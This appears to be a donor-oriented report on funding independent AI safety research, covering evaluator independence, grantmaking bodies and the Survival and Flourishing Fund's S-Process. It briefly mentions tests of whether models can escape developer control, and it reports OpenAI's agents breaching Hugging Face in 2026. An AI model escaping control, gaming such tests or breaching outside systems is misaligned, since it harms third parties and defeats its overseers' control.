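A researcher who leaves a nonprofit for a frontier company may improve the company's safeguards, and can use models there that no nonprofit has. But the donor has paid to train a company employee, and the nonprofit has one fewer person able to criticise the company in public. People often complain that the field's training fellowships work as internships for the companies. Before funding a fellowship to build independent research, a donor should find out where earlier fellows went.

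Donors also have to consider that successful safety research may help companies build more capable AI. FAR.AI hopes its research directions could be as transformative as reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they prefer. Safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind helped develop this technique, and it later helped make chatbots useful enough to sell.

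The risk varies by project. A technique that makes a model more reliable also makes it a better product, while a test for whether a model can escape its developer's control is less useful commercially, although developers may train their models to score well on it. The revenue argument is therefore weakest for the projects companies most want, and a donor needs some other reason to be the first to fund work that a company would gladly pay for.

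### Different institutions, different mistakes

If every safety researcher worked for one of a few companies, an assumption those companies shared could go unchallenged. Outside groups may choose different problems, distrust different evidence and notice things that insiders have become used to.

A second group helps less if it tends to make the same mistakes as the first. Suppose each of two reviewers has a 30% chance of missing a certain flaw. If their errors are unrelated, the chance that both miss it is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. If their errors have a correlation of ρ (0 for unrelated, 1 for identical), the chance is 0.3² + ρ × 0.3 × 0.7. That is 19.5% for a correlation of 0.5 and 30% for a correlation of 1, the same as with one reviewer.

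Nobody has measured this correlation for AI safety groups, but there are reasons to think it is well above zero. Many of the groups share a main funder. SE Gyges quotes METR's acknowledgement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR also worked from Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. People who read the same essays and discuss them with each other may come to consider the same risks important and overlook the same alternatives.

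Despite those ties, METR and Anthropic reached different conclusions about the early warning threshold from much of the same evidence. METR's own staff also disagreed about how much Anthropic had sped up. Social closeness may still narrow the range of questions people ask.

For a donor who accepts this argument, a tenth group with the same background and methods is worth less than a second group with different ones. Such a donor has reason to fund researchers who doubt the field's usual assumptions, including some who think it exaggerates the danger. Schmidt Sciences' first AI safety programme, whose grantees included both Yoshua Bengio and Arvind Narayanan, came closer to this variety than a portfolio of groups that all share an office.

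### What evaluators accept from companies

METR publishes the clearest funding policy of the evaluators discussed here. METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies and cannot take donations that employees of frontier companies make or direct. Its money comes from foundations, individuals and pooled funds, with some from the British AI Security Institute and a small part from a contract with the European AI Office.

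METR accepts what it calls "significant free tokens". AI companies measure and charge for use of their models in tokens, which are small pieces of text, so free tokens are free use of the product. METR uses them for evaluations, research and engineering. For the November assessment, it took no payment from Anthropic but used free tokens, mainly to analyse data.

SE Gyges argues that tokens worth millions of dollars make METR financially dependent on the companies, whatever it says about cash. This is partly right. An evaluator has to use a model to test it, and few people would call that access a gift. Free tokens for METR's other research are closer to a donation, because METR would have to find the money elsewhere if a company stopped supplying them. Disclosing this dependence does not remove it. A donor could remove much of it by paying for the tokens METR uses in its other research.

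SE Gyges also thinks METR is far too small to check a company with thousands of employees. METR had about 35 staff in September 2026, and only some of them evaluate models. Its size is a good reason not to treat it as a regulator, but a weaker reason not to fund it, since more money would let it hire. SE Gyges also claims that METR is not meaningfully independent, but METR's November disagreement with Anthropic, published after SE Gyges wrote, is evidence against that.

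Redwood Research also works directly with the companies. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI brought in Redwood as one of two outside groups to investigate after OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face in 2026. Coefficient Giving is a major funder of Redwood, so the group did not need OpenAI's money to exist. Donors should still ask Redwood directly whether it takes a fee or free model use for a particular investigation.

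Apollo Research is a public-benefit company, so it can sell services as well as receive grants. Selling services could make it less dependent on donors but more dependent on customers. A donor should ask Apollo which frontier companies pay it, what share of its income they provide, and whether the same staff sell to those companies and publish findings about them. SFF's limits on its 2026 grant to Apollo are one way to fund research without subsidising a commercial product.

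Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that independent evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate, or depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial condition better than the operational one, because it needs Anthropic's permission to study Anthropic's private records. Shares owned by an evaluator's donors are a further problem, which Anthropic's test does not cover if it applies only to the evaluator's own holdings.

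### Universities, government institutes and for-profit firms

Nonprofits are not the only alternative to the companies' own teams. The other options have different weaknesses:

| | Access to company systems | Independence | Speed | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universities | Mostly released models, with extra access from some companies | Salaries do not depend on AI companies, but some researchers have company posts or grants | Often slow | Usually below well-funded nonprofits |
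| Government institutes | Often early access, by agreement | No need for company revenue, but politicians can change their priorities | Quick tests are possible if companies allow enough time | Public-sector salaries |
| For-profit safety firms | Set by contract | Their customers may be the companies they assess | Often fast | Can include shares |
| Nonprofits | Set by agreement, which companies may end | Depends on donors and on continued access | Can be fast once funded | Varies widely, without shares |

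Universities suit questions that can wait and that researchers can study on released models. The Future of Life Institute's first call took more than five months from the announcement of Elon Musk's gift to the choice of teams, nearly four times as long as Resolution's grant took. University researchers also have to fit a project around teaching and students' degrees. Resolution considers universities too slow because it thinks AI may soon surpass people. A donor who expects slower AI progress has less reason to pay extra for faster research.

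Governments, unlike donors, can pass laws that require companies to cooperate. Without such a law, an official institute has some of the same problems as METR. The British AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before release but could not properly check "the effectiveness of the final configuration", according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). Despite its public funding and technical skill, the institute could not insist on a complete test, and OpenAI had no obligation to follow its advice.

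For-profit firms can grow by selling their work and can offer shares to people who might otherwise join a frontier company. Anthropic uses the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator alongside METR and SecureBio, which works on biological risks. A large consultancy can supply far more staff than a small charity. But a reviewer paid by the company it reviews has a reason to please that company. The law imposes duties on financial auditors to address the same problem, but no comparable rules bind firms that evaluate AI.

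Donors can also combine these options. A donor might pay a university group to invent a test, a nonprofit to run it on each new model, and policy researchers to work out how a government could require it. Nonprofits are the best choice for running the test, because academics get little credit for that work and a paid contractor might be less strict. A university may do theory that needs no private data as well as a nonprofit and at lower cost, unless the work requires a large full-time team.

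### Questions to ask before choosing a nonprofit

A donor can put most of these questions to the organisation itself, and should ask for documents where they exist.

- Who would pay for this work if the donor did not? If a frontier company would, what is gained by doing it outside?
- Which private models, data or staff does the project need? If a company withdrew them halfway through, what could the researchers still finish?
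- Who may block, delay or redact the results, and may the researchers tell readers when this happens? The signed agreement is better evidence than a general policy.
- What has the organisation received from AI companies in the past three years, including tokens, computing power and event sponsorship? Could it replace these at market prices?
- Has it published a result that a company it works with disliked, or one that its own donors disliked?
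- Which senior researchers have left, where did they go, and who could lead the project if its present leader took a company job?
- If the research succeeds, who will be able to use it first, and will it make AI systems more capable as well as safer?
- Does the group bring a method or a point of view that the donor's other grantees lack?
- How much of the budget comes from the largest funder, and how many months could the group keep working without it?

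## Choosing who will pick the grants

A donor funding independent research needs someone to choose the projects. The donor can hire staff or share another donor's, take advice but make the final decision, pay into a pooled fund, or give budgets to individuals who know the field. These arrangements differ most in how they find projects. A large staff can look for someone to start a new organisation, while part-time evaluators mostly choose among the people who apply.

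### A large staff: Coefficient Giving

Cari Tuna told Stanford PACS that she and Dustin Moskovitz backed a separate team, instead of hiring staff at Good Ventures, because they wanted "shared infrastructure" that other donors could use too. Manifund counts 217 people at Coefficient Giving, including 43 who make grants on AI-focused teams. It estimates that about 75 people support the AI work, including a share of the operations, communications and partnerships staff.

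At Coefficient Giving, one grantmaker investigates each proposal, and a typical grant then needs active approval from only one other person. Coefficient Giving adopted this rule to speed up its decisions. It approved the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman's $10 million grant 12 days after the first conversation. But applicants to its open call for training programmes and similar projects can wait up to three months.

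Its AI staff find grants in three ways, according to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, by Luke Muehlhauser, a longtime grantmaker there. They consider proposals that people send in, and often reshape them. They renew earlier grants and push the best performers to expand. They also create new grantees by identifying work that nobody is doing, recruiting a founder and helping that person start quickly. Muehlhauser's examples of missing organisations include a credible scorecard of AI companies and more specialist auditors.

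Creating an organisation takes far more staff time per dollar than answering an application. Coefficient's staff still moved toward creating organisations as they came to expect faster AI progress, and they closed an open call to free up the time. Researchers who had an idea but no contact at Coefficient then had one fewer way to apply for funding.

The grants have grown as well. They range from $12,000 to $160 million, and most of Coefficient's catastrophic-risk grants above $20 million date from 2026. The average grant on the AI fund's public list rose from $1.7 million in 2025 to $3.2 million in the first ten months of 2026. Adding three large grants missing from that list raises the 2026 average to about $6.2 million. Coefficient says it committed $168 million to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and that it expects to commit more than $1 billion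 in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

Redwood Research is one of the grantees that Coefficient encouraged to expand. Smith reported a $36 million grant from November 2025, and Stan wrote on 4 September 2026 that Redwood "runs on" that grant. Five days later, Coefficient announced that its staff had recently recommended a separate grant of more than $70 million for the next two years. Neither Smith nor Coefficient says whether the second grant replaced any unpaid part of the first. If it did not, the two total more than $106 million.

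Coefficient's main weakness is a shortage of staff time. Muehlhauser expected a new AI grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million, yet Coefficient often hires fewer people than it plans to. A commenter on his post, who had been a temporary evaluator for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), named five organisations that could each use another $10 million. The commenter asked why SFF's evaluators could direct millions after a month or two of work while Coefficient's money went unspent.

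Muehlhauser replied that some organisations want other funders, and that others could use more money but not well enough to meet Coefficient's standard. Those are good reasons for Coefficient to hold back. He also said that some organisations had found new uses for money since their last grant, and that others were in a queue that staff could not get to soon. These reasons support the commenter, because a donor willing to investigate less could fund those organisations now.

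Seeking out founders can also bias renewal decisions in a way that ordinary applications do not. The same staff choose the problem, pick the founder and later decide on renewal, so they have a stake in seeing a project they created as a success.

### Project Tailwind

On 9 September 2026 Coefficient opened a call for people to found AI safety organisations. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* describes a public call combined with talent scouts, a bounty for referring a successful founder, direct approaches to candidates, and pitch days. Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* sets out three sizes of funding:

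- **Pre-seed:** $200,000 to $2 million for 9 to 18 months, to develop an idea and build a team. Founders do not need a legal entity yet.
- **Seed:** $2 million to $20 million for 18 to 36 months, to launch and grow. Founders need a legal entity or a fiscal sponsor.
- **Scale:** $20 million to $200 million or more, for an exceptional founding team or an organisation with a strong record.

Coefficient asks promising candidates for a proposal covering their record and plans, then invites them to a short pitch meeting. Especially strong candidates can skip the proposal. Coefficient aims to decide and pay soon after the meeting. A founder whose idea is going well can ask for seed money three months into a pre-seed grant. For-profit founders are eligible, but Coefficient expects to fund a company only if it is a public-benefit corporation.

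With this call, Coefficient is partly trying to reverse the movement of researchers from nonprofits to AI companies. It thinks many people at frontier companies could do more good by starting their own projects, and it offers competitive salaries to make that easier.

The screening puts outsiders at a disadvantage. Software discards submissions that seem AI-generated or unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI, and Coefficient does not promise a reply to the rest. Programs that detect AI writing make mistakes, so a founder could lose a chance at $2 million and never find out why. The $200,000 minimum also rules out anyone who needs $30,000 to test an idea.

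### An adviser and a pooled fund: Longview and Astralis

Longview Philanthropy, which the barrister Natalie Cargill founded in 2018, works mainly as an adviser. Its staff design a giving strategy for a wealthy donor and recommend grants, and the donor decides whether to fund them. Longview also runs funds for which its staff choose the grants. One of these, the Frontier AI Fund, supported 18 organisations in its first nine months.

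Ten of Longview's 37 staff work in its AI programme. They find most grants through their own research, and none of Longview's occasional open calls was live on 1 November 2026, so a researcher they have not noticed has little chance of funding. When Longview advises a donor, the donor must also approve each grant, and a busy donor can take longer to decide than the adviser did. Donors have little information with which to check Longview's judgement from outside, since the only figure it publishes for a single fund is that count of 18 organisations.

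Donors to a pooled fund choose the fund and let its staff choose the grants. The Astralis Foundation, for example, is paid for by more than a dozen donors, none of them dominant. Its 12 staff concentrate on AI safety in Asia, including China, and in Europe. In its first 18 months, it gave more than $30 million to more than 15 organisations, an average of about $2 million each.

Astralis Foundation normally takes no unsolicited funding requests, but in autumn 2026 it ran an open call with Macroscopic. The call, *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026), offered about $10 million for work on how countries such as Britain, Japan and Canada can help make AI safer. Most grants were to be between $100,000 and $2 million. The first application was meant to take less than an hour, and applicants were to get an initial answer within four weeks and a final one within eight.

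A pooled fund spreads the cost of expert staff over many donors, but no donor can veto a grant. The fund's staff may also avoid unusual projects that one large contributor would dislike. Astralis faces a more immediate test of its capacity in 2026, when it plans to raise and direct about $100 million, more than three times what it gave in its first 18 months.

Independent assessments of these grantmakers are scarce. Giving What We Can, a charity that advises donors, had relied on two funds for its recommendations on catastrophic risks, the Long-Term Future Fund and Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund, but both are closing. *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026) reports that the charity approached eight possible replacements for assessment in 2026. Only one was available and ready, and that fund works on nuclear weapons. Giving What We Can plans more assessments in early 2027.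 Until then, donors to AI safety have to assess grantmakers largely by themselves.

### Many small decisions: Manifund and BlueDot Impact

Manifund lets anyone post a proposal publicly and anyone fund it. It also gives budgets to regrantors, who each decide alone which projects to fund. *Reviewing AI safety regranting* (Richardson, 2025) put these budgets at $50,000 to $400,000. Grants can go through in days, and the platform runs on the equivalent of about two full-time staff. In the first ten months of 2026, it sent $7.05 million to about 167 projects, an average of about $42,000 each.

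Manifund's best-known success is Timaeus, a research group that later merged into Resolution. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) reports that four regrantors, including Anthropic safety researcher Evan Hubinger, gave Timaeus its first $143,000 in August 2023. Manifund argues that giving depends on rare successes, so a few of them can prove the programme's value.

That claim is too strong, because Manifund picked the example after seeing how it turned out, and other funders, who gave Timaeus more, might have started it a few months later. A fairer test would follow every regrant from 2023 and compare the results with those of similar projects that regrantors turned down. Richardson's more modest claim, that Manifund's regrantors were the first to fund Timaeus though not its largest funders, is easier to accept.

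Regrantors tend to fund people they already know or can easily find. Because nobody else has to agree, they can back an odd idea that a committee would reject, and a bad choice costs only part of one budget. Public proposals let other donors join in, but they don't suit security-sensitive work or people who would be embarrassed to fail publicly at raising money.

BlueDot Impact makes much smaller grants. By 1 November 2026, it had made 1,276 grants totaling $9.15 million, an average of about $7,200. Its Rapid Grants pay up to $20,000. The application takes about 15 minutes, and applicants wait five days on average. People moving into full-time work on AI safety or biosecurity can get up to $200,000, with an average wait of 12 days. New projects can apply for $20,000 to $200,000 and hear back in about four weeks.

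In September Coefficient handed its programme for people changing careers to BlueDot, along with a grant to support it. The division of labour makes sense, since a Coefficient grantmaker who spends a week on a $20,000 grant has a week less for a $20 million one. But BlueDot's staff cannot look closely at so many applicants. Two of the 18 people on its website are "Talent Investors", and none has a job title that mentions grants. BlueDot also trains newcomers, so its staff may find it easier to trust their former students. A single mistaken grant costs little money, but it can lead someone to give up a secure job for a field that may not hire them.

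### How the Long-Term Future Fund declined

For years, individuals with small projects applied to the Long-Term Future Fund. It was one of the original funds in EA Funds, a group of donation funds launched in 2017 by the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that supports the effective altruism movement. Its managers worked part-time and spent most of their week on research or running other organisations. According to EA Funds, it made more than 820 grants over its lifetime, worth just under $35 million in total, an average of about $42,000 each.

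Bergal, Habryka and colleagues (2021) reported in *December 2021* that their fund gave $2.1 million to 34 recipients in the second half of 2021. It accepted 54% of the applications it did not reject at first sight. In the years up to 2024, the fund gave about $5 million to $6 million a year, in 100 to 200 grants. Its public database shows only 20 grants in 2025, worth $1.2 million, and 13 in 2026, worth $0.69 million. EA Funds' chart shows more for 2026, with 18 grants worth $1.52 million, but this is still far below the earlier level.

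In 2023, the problem had seemed to be a lack of money. EA Funds was trying to raise about $2.7 million for the fund over six months, and by that December donors had claimed all of a $3.5 million matching offer from Open Philanthropy. The fund was also losing people. EA Funds announced that the fund's chair, who had joined Open Philanthropy's staff, planned to step down to make the two funders more separate. It expected a replacement to be hard to find.

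When the managers closed the fund in August 2026, it still had about $3.7 million, three times what it had given in the whole of 2025. A lack of money therefore cannot explain the end. In EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, the outgoing lead, Caleb Parikh, gave these reasons, in a personal capacity:

- Other grantmakers had set up large programmes for the kinds of work that few people funded in 2017.
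- The managers had other work that seemed more valuable. One of them, Oliver Habryka, had started the funding platform Lightcone Commons.
- Grants to individuals, companies and projects close to policy created legal work and risks to the charity's reputation. Parikh had begun to limit what he considered to what the charity could easily handle.
- Full-time grantmaking would have given the managers less contact with actual research, which they thought made their judgement better.

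The last reason shows the weakness of the part-time model. Parikh accepted that small grants benefit greatly from dedicated staff, but neither he nor his colleagues wanted that job. Busy researchers will help a fund choose grants only while they think it is a good use of their time. Once Parikh and his colleagues had better options, applicants had nobody whose main job was to answer them.

The fund's successor, the Transformative AI Fund, has a full-time head, Lowe Lundin. It started with about $900,000 of the old fund's money and usually makes grants of less than $150,000. The fund says it responds in six to eight weeks, though it warns of a longer wait on the application form. On 1 November its first grants were not yet public, so donors could judge the new fund only by its plans and staff.

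### What an open call costs

An open call finds people no grantmaker knows. EA Funds expects a meaningful share of its best grants to go to projects it would never have thought to request. But people must spend time writing and reading applications, most of which fail.

The donor Anton Makiievskyi funded a $1 million grant round in July 2026 on a new platform, grantmaking.ai. The launch post, *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai*, announced grants of $5,000 to $50,000 for each successful project, including those run by individuals without a legal entity. Most of each application was public. The organisers set aside $100,000 for grants chosen by the people who wrote the most useful comments. Manifund's *grantmaking.ai* (2026) lists the three reviewers: Gavin Leech, a co-founder of a research consultancy; Ryan Kidd, who runs the research training programme MATS; and Marcus Abramovitch,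 a trader and donor.

The organisers received 581 applications and screened out 143. Reviewers endorsed 91, and 33 received money, or 5.7% of applications. The average grant was $30,303. At least 58 endorsed projects therefore received nothing, and funding 58 more at the average size would have cost another $1.76 million.

The organisers did not publish how long applying and reviewing took, so these figures are rough estimates. If each application took two hours to write, applicants spent 1,162 hours, or 35 for every project funded. If the reviewers spent 15 minutes on each application and two more hours on each of the 91 they endorsed, they spent about 327 hours, or 109 each. The timetable left 15 days between the priority deadline and the last decisions, so on these assumptions each reviewer would have had to work more than full-time throughout.

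Applicants to other open rounds have similar odds. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) reports 42 grants from 654 applications, or 6.4%, for a programme that covers many subjects besides AI. The programme's organiser admitted turning down some great ideas because the evaluators could not study them deeply enough.

Organisers can waste less of applicants' time by using short forms, as BlueDot does, or by sharing applications. Lightcone Commons imports applications from grantmaking.ai, so an application that one funder rejects may still get a grant from another.

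### A choice for $200,000 and for $20 million a year

The entry points below come mostly from Manifund's bulletin of 1 November 2026.

| | Who decides | Time to decision | Terms for outside donors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Investigator and usually one approver | 12 days in one fast case, up to 3 months for open calls | Seeks donors of more than $250,000 a year |
| Longview Philanthropy | Donor, or staff for its own funds | No stated time | $1m a year for advice, over $100,000 for private funds |
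| Astralis Foundation | Staff | Up to 8 weeks in its 2026 call | Donors must meet its gift policy |
| Manifund | One regrantor, or the donor | Days | No stated minimum |
| BlueDot Impact | Staff | 5 days to 4 weeks on average | No public appeal for donations |
| Transformative AI Fund | Staff | 6 to 8 weeks, currently longer | Donors of any size |

Suppose two donors are new to the field and want to fund research. The first has $200,000 a year, slightly less than Coefficient looks for. An open call would be a poor use of this donor's time. At grantmaking.ai's average grant size and success rate, $200,000 would fund six or seven projects from about 116 applicants.

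This donor could give $50,000 each to two Manifund regrantors after reading about their earlier grants. New grants are also public, so the donor can see within a year what each regrantor chose. The donor could hold the other $100,000 until the Transformative AI Fund publishes its first report, which EA Funds has promised before the end of 2026. If the grants in the report look sensible, the donor could give the $100,000 to the fund, adding about a ninth to its starting money. If the report is late or lacks detail, the money could go to the regrantors instead. A donor who would never read these reports is better off putting the whole sum into a Longview fund, even though it publishes less.

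The second donor, with $20 million a year, could afford a staff. Manifund's forecasts for 2026 imply that Coefficient and Longview each direct $11 million to $13 million per person working on AI, so at the same ratio this donor would need about two people. At $300,000 each, they would cost 3% of the budget. But two people cannot know every part of the field well, and even Coefficient struggles to hire good grantmakers.

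The donor would do better to start with one experienced employee who chooses and checks outside judges. The donor could spend $10 million on Longview's recommendations and give $5 million to Astralis for its work in Asia and Europe. Another $3 million could go to ten regrantors, with $300,000 each. The employee could grant $1.5 million directly, leaving $500,000 for salary and legal costs.

Coefficient advises major donors free of charge, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, and the employee should ask what it knows about any large applicant. However, following its recommendations for the whole budget would add only about 2% to the money Coefficient already directs and would not give the field a second opinion. With Longview, the donor keeps the final decision, so if the employee disagrees with Longview about a grant, the donor can compare their arguments before paying.

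## Letting several evaluators compete, as Jaan Tallinn does

Jaan Tallinn gives much of his money on the advice of evaluators who do not have to agree with each other. In each main round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), about a dozen part-time evaluators, called recommenders, review the same applications and work out how they would spend his money. Tallinn then decides how much each recommender directs. SFF calls this the S-Process, for "simulation process", because its software lets the donor and the recommenders try out many ways of sharing the decisions before anyone commits money.

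### Applying, and getting an advance

Applicants to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) fill in one online form, which is open all year. The deadline for the 2026 Main Round was 22 April. Nonprofits need charity status or a fiscal sponsor, and individual researchers need a sponsor. SFF funds companies in the US, Britain, Canada and Australia, and may attach stricter conditions elsewhere. By default, grantees must release what they produce under open licences, which could affect start-ups that hope to sell their software. SFF makes exceptions for work such as tamper-detecting components, which might be less effective if their design were public.

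Applicants use the same form to request a speculation grant, an advance from one of SFF's "speculators". Tallinn or an SFF adviser chooses the speculators and gives them budgets, and they can approve grants without waiting for the round. Most recipients get the money within a month.

The advance is also the usual way into the round. SFF guarantees an evaluation only to applicants who receive a speculation grant within two weeks of the deadline. A recommender can add another application by hand, but more than 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had a speculation grant. That percentage doesn't measure a new applicant's chances, because it leaves out everyone the speculators turned down.

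The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) deducts the advance from the final award. In 2025, METR had already received $120,000 of the $548,000 that the recommenders settled on. The Secure AI Project kept the $520,000 it had received, even though the recommenders later settled on only $383,000. Such overpayments came to $0.59 million across the 2025 round, according to SFF, or less than 2% of the total, which is a small cost for paying grantees months earlier.

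### Curves and turns

For each application, recommenders enter a curve showing how much good each additional dollar would do, instead of proposing a grant size. A group's first $100,000 might pay for a researcher, while the tenth $100,000 might only add to its reserves. In the 2021 version of the software, a recommender set the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would be useless, and the shape of the curve between those two points. The recommenders discuss the applications in several meetings and can change their curves until the last meeting ends.

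The software then simulates the spending. Recommenders take turns giving a small sum, $1,000 in the 2021 version, to whichever project they value funding most at that point, given what each project has already received from all sources.

Suppose two recommenders, A and B, have three turns each and place $100,000 per turn. They have entered these values for three projects:

| | First $100,000 | Second $100,000 | Third $100,000 |
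|---|---|---|---|
| A on project X | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| A on project Y | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| A on project Z | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B on project X | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| B on project Y | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| B on project Z | 9 | 6 | 3 |

A first gives $100,000 to X, a grant it values at 10. B then gives $100,000 to Z, which it values at 9. A gives X a second $100,000 (8), and B gives Z a second $100,000 (6). On the last turns, A gives Y its first $100,000 (7) rather than giving X a third (6). B gives Z a third $100,000 (3) because it values another $100,000 for X or Y at only 2. X ends up with $200,000, Y with $100,000 and Z with $300,000.

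A committee that averaged the curves first would divide the money differently. The averages are 8, 6 and 4 for X; 5, 4 and 3 for Y; and 4.5, 3 and 1.5 for Z. Funding the six most valuable steps gives X $300,000, Y $200,000 and Z $100,000. Z receives three times as much when the recommenders take turns, even though A thinks it is worthless.

SFF designed the S-Process to favour projects that at least one recommender is excited about over projects that everyone quite likes. It even funds projects that some recommenders oppose. In 2025, a company called Ovelle Bio received a recommendation of $667,000, although at least two recommenders publicly withheld their endorsement.

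Tallinn influences the result by entering his own curves, which show how much he values letting each recommender direct more money. In the example, suppose he gives A four turns and B two. Z then drops to $200,000, and A's extra $100,000 goes to either X or Y. If he instead gives A two turns and B four, the totals stay the same, because B uses its extra turn to give Y the $100,000 that A no longer can. The donor's preference between recommenders therefore matters most for projects that only one of them would fund.

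Taking turns also rewards recommenders who leave popular projects to others. B thinks the first $100,000 for X is worth 6, but pays nothing toward it because A funds it first. If A had entered 5.5 and 5.2 for the first two steps of X, instead of the honest 10 and 8, A would have spent the first two turns on Y, and B would have paid half of X's funding. Each project would have received $200,000. By A's true values, that result is worth 31, compared with 25 when A enters honest values.

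A would need a good idea of B's curves to try this, but recommenders can see each other's notes. The main safeguard is the donor, who can direct less money through a recommender whose curves look dishonest. In 2025 Tallinn could also make some final adjustments to the amounts the software produced. He can also make grants that the process did not recommend. SFF can withdraw a recommendation before payment, as it did in October 2026.

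Recommenders' ties to applicants need a separate rule. In the 2021 round, recommenders with a conflict of interest could answer questions about an applicant but could not fund it. Two of the 2025 recommenders, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which received a recommendation of $1.6 million that year, almost all of it from recommenders in a different group. A rule like the one from 2021 stops recommenders from funding their own employer, but their fellow recommenders may still want to stay on good terms with them.

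### Freedom, fairness and an artificial average

SFF's main round has three groups of recommenders, called tracks. In 2025 and 2026, the Main Track had six recommenders, and the Freedom and Fairness Tracks had three each. Applicants can flag their work for the Freedom or Fairness Track, but recommenders in every track may fund any eligible application.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Freedom and Fairness Tracks* (2026) explains why SFF added the special tracks in 2024. SFF thinks the political right tends to champion some values and the left others, so a group that seeks consensus may neglect both. SFF uses the Freedom Track to look for ways to stop AI from concentrating authority in governments or companies, and the Fairness Track to look for ways to use AI to help people with little power. It says neither track is meant to support left-wing or right-wing politics in general.

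In practice, the tracks affect who judges applications more than which work gets funded. The Freedom Track's recommenders directed $13.99 million in 2025, compared with an estimate of $2 million to $4 million. But applications flagged only for freedom received $1.11 million across all tracks. Much of the Freedom Track's money went to general AI safety groups, including $1.56 million to MIRI.

The Fairness Track had the same estimate and number of recommenders but directed only $1.8 million, or $0.6 million per recommender, compared with about $2.5 million in the Main Track and $4.7 million in the Freedom Track. A track that impresses Tallinn can direct several times its estimate, so SFF's estimates are not fixed budgets.

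SFF also creates a simulated recommender from the average of everyone's curves, with equal weight for each person. This Synthetic Mean Recommender directed $3.58 million in 2025, about a tenth of the total. It helps projects that many people like but nobody puts first. These five recommendations from 2025, in thousands of dollars, show the range:

| | Main | Freedom | Fairness | Average | Total |
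|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecureBio | 754 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 754 |
| MIRI | 46 | 1,561 | 0 | 0 | 1,607 |
| AI & Democracy Foundation | 0 | 0 | 195 | 0 | 195 |
| FAR.AI | 63 | 10 | 170 | 676 | 919 |
| METR | 192 | 265 | 15 | 76 | 548 |

FAR.AI got nearly three-quarters of its recommendation from the average. By contrast, 30 of the 88 recommendations on the 2025 list came entirely from one track. One of these was $200,000 for AI Safety Camp, from the Freedom Track. If SFF had asked only the six Main Track recommenders, the camp might have received nothing that year.

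### Matching pledges

Since 2025, applicants have been able to take some or all of their money as a matching pledge, which Tallinn pays only if they raise money elsewhere. The applicant chooses the deadline and how much Tallinn adds to each outside dollar, from 25 cents to four dollars. Applicants who choose a pledge get a higher score, because the algorithm also counts the good that the outside money would do.

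The rates strongly affect how easily a group can collect. The Flourishing Future Foundation chose a rate of 3 in 2025, so it needed to raise only $90,000 to claim its full $270,000. FAR.AI chose 0.25, so it needed $2.88 million to claim $719,000. METR received $120,000 of its 2025 recommendation as an advance and the rest as a pledge, so it had to raise $428,000 from others to get the same amount from Tallinn.

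SFF hopes the pledges will bring in new donors and make its grantees less dependent on it. The pledges can do this only if they attract some outside money that would not have arrived anyway. If FAR.AI can count payments from the other funders behind its $30 million, it could claim the whole pledge without finding a new donor, and the pledge would work much like an ordinary grant. The number of first-time donors who gave before each deadline would be a better test of whether the pledges worked.

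### What Tallinn asks for and what the rounds fund

Tallinn gives recommenders written guidance on his philanthropic priorities, but they may support work outside it, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) expects that they sometimes will. His special rounds show his priorities more directly. In 2024 he funded a round on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, devices that could let an AI chip prove or enforce limits on its use. For 2026, SFF announced separate rounds on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, each estimated at $2 million to $4 million. The self-enhancement round is based on the idea that people who can enhance their own intelligence may be able to keep pace with AI.

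SFF has consistently given more than it predicted in recent years. The figures up to 2024 come from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*:

| Round | Estimate | Total |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | $10m | $21m |
| Second half of 2023 | $9m–$21m | $21.29m, including Lightspeed Grants |
| 2024 | $5m–$15m | $19.86m |
| 2024, hardware | $1m–$4m | $4.1m |
| 2025 | $10m–$20m | $34.92m |
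| 2026 Main Round | $14m–$28m | $63.64m |

The last two totals include matching pledges. The published recommendations for the 2026 Main Round add up to $63.13 million. The other $0.5 million or so is probably advances that exceeded the final recommendations, as in 2025.

The jump in 2026 came from a second donor, Dustin Moskovitz. Tallinn's share was slightly smaller than the year before. Of the 115 entries on the list, 70 name both donors and 45 name only Tallinn. Their shares of the same project could be very different. For example, Apollo Research was to get $306,000 from Moskovitz and $9,000 from Tallinn.

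The largest recommendation, $3.68 million, went to Lightcone Infrastructure, a nonprofit that runs the online forum LessWrong and has launched a rival to SFF. Other recipients have little or nothing to do with AI safety research. The Longevity Escape Velocity Foundation, which works on ageing, was recommended for $1.36 million, and PauseAI Global, which campaigns for a halt to advanced AI, was recommended for $1.5 million.

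Donors can also use the recommenders' work after a round is over, without having joined it. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) lists recommendations beyond the amounts Tallinn funded.

### A recommender's complaints and SFC's reply

Before SFF settled the 2026 grants, one of the six Main Track recommenders published *SFF is very suboptimal*, a detailed criticism of the process. Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), which runs the software and the rounds, replied in the comments.

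| Complaint | SFC's reply |
|---|---|
| SFC told recommenders to expect 30 hours of work, but the required tasks took far longer. | The round had about 200 proposals, up from about 120 in 2025. Recommenders had to skim them all but form opinions on only 50. |
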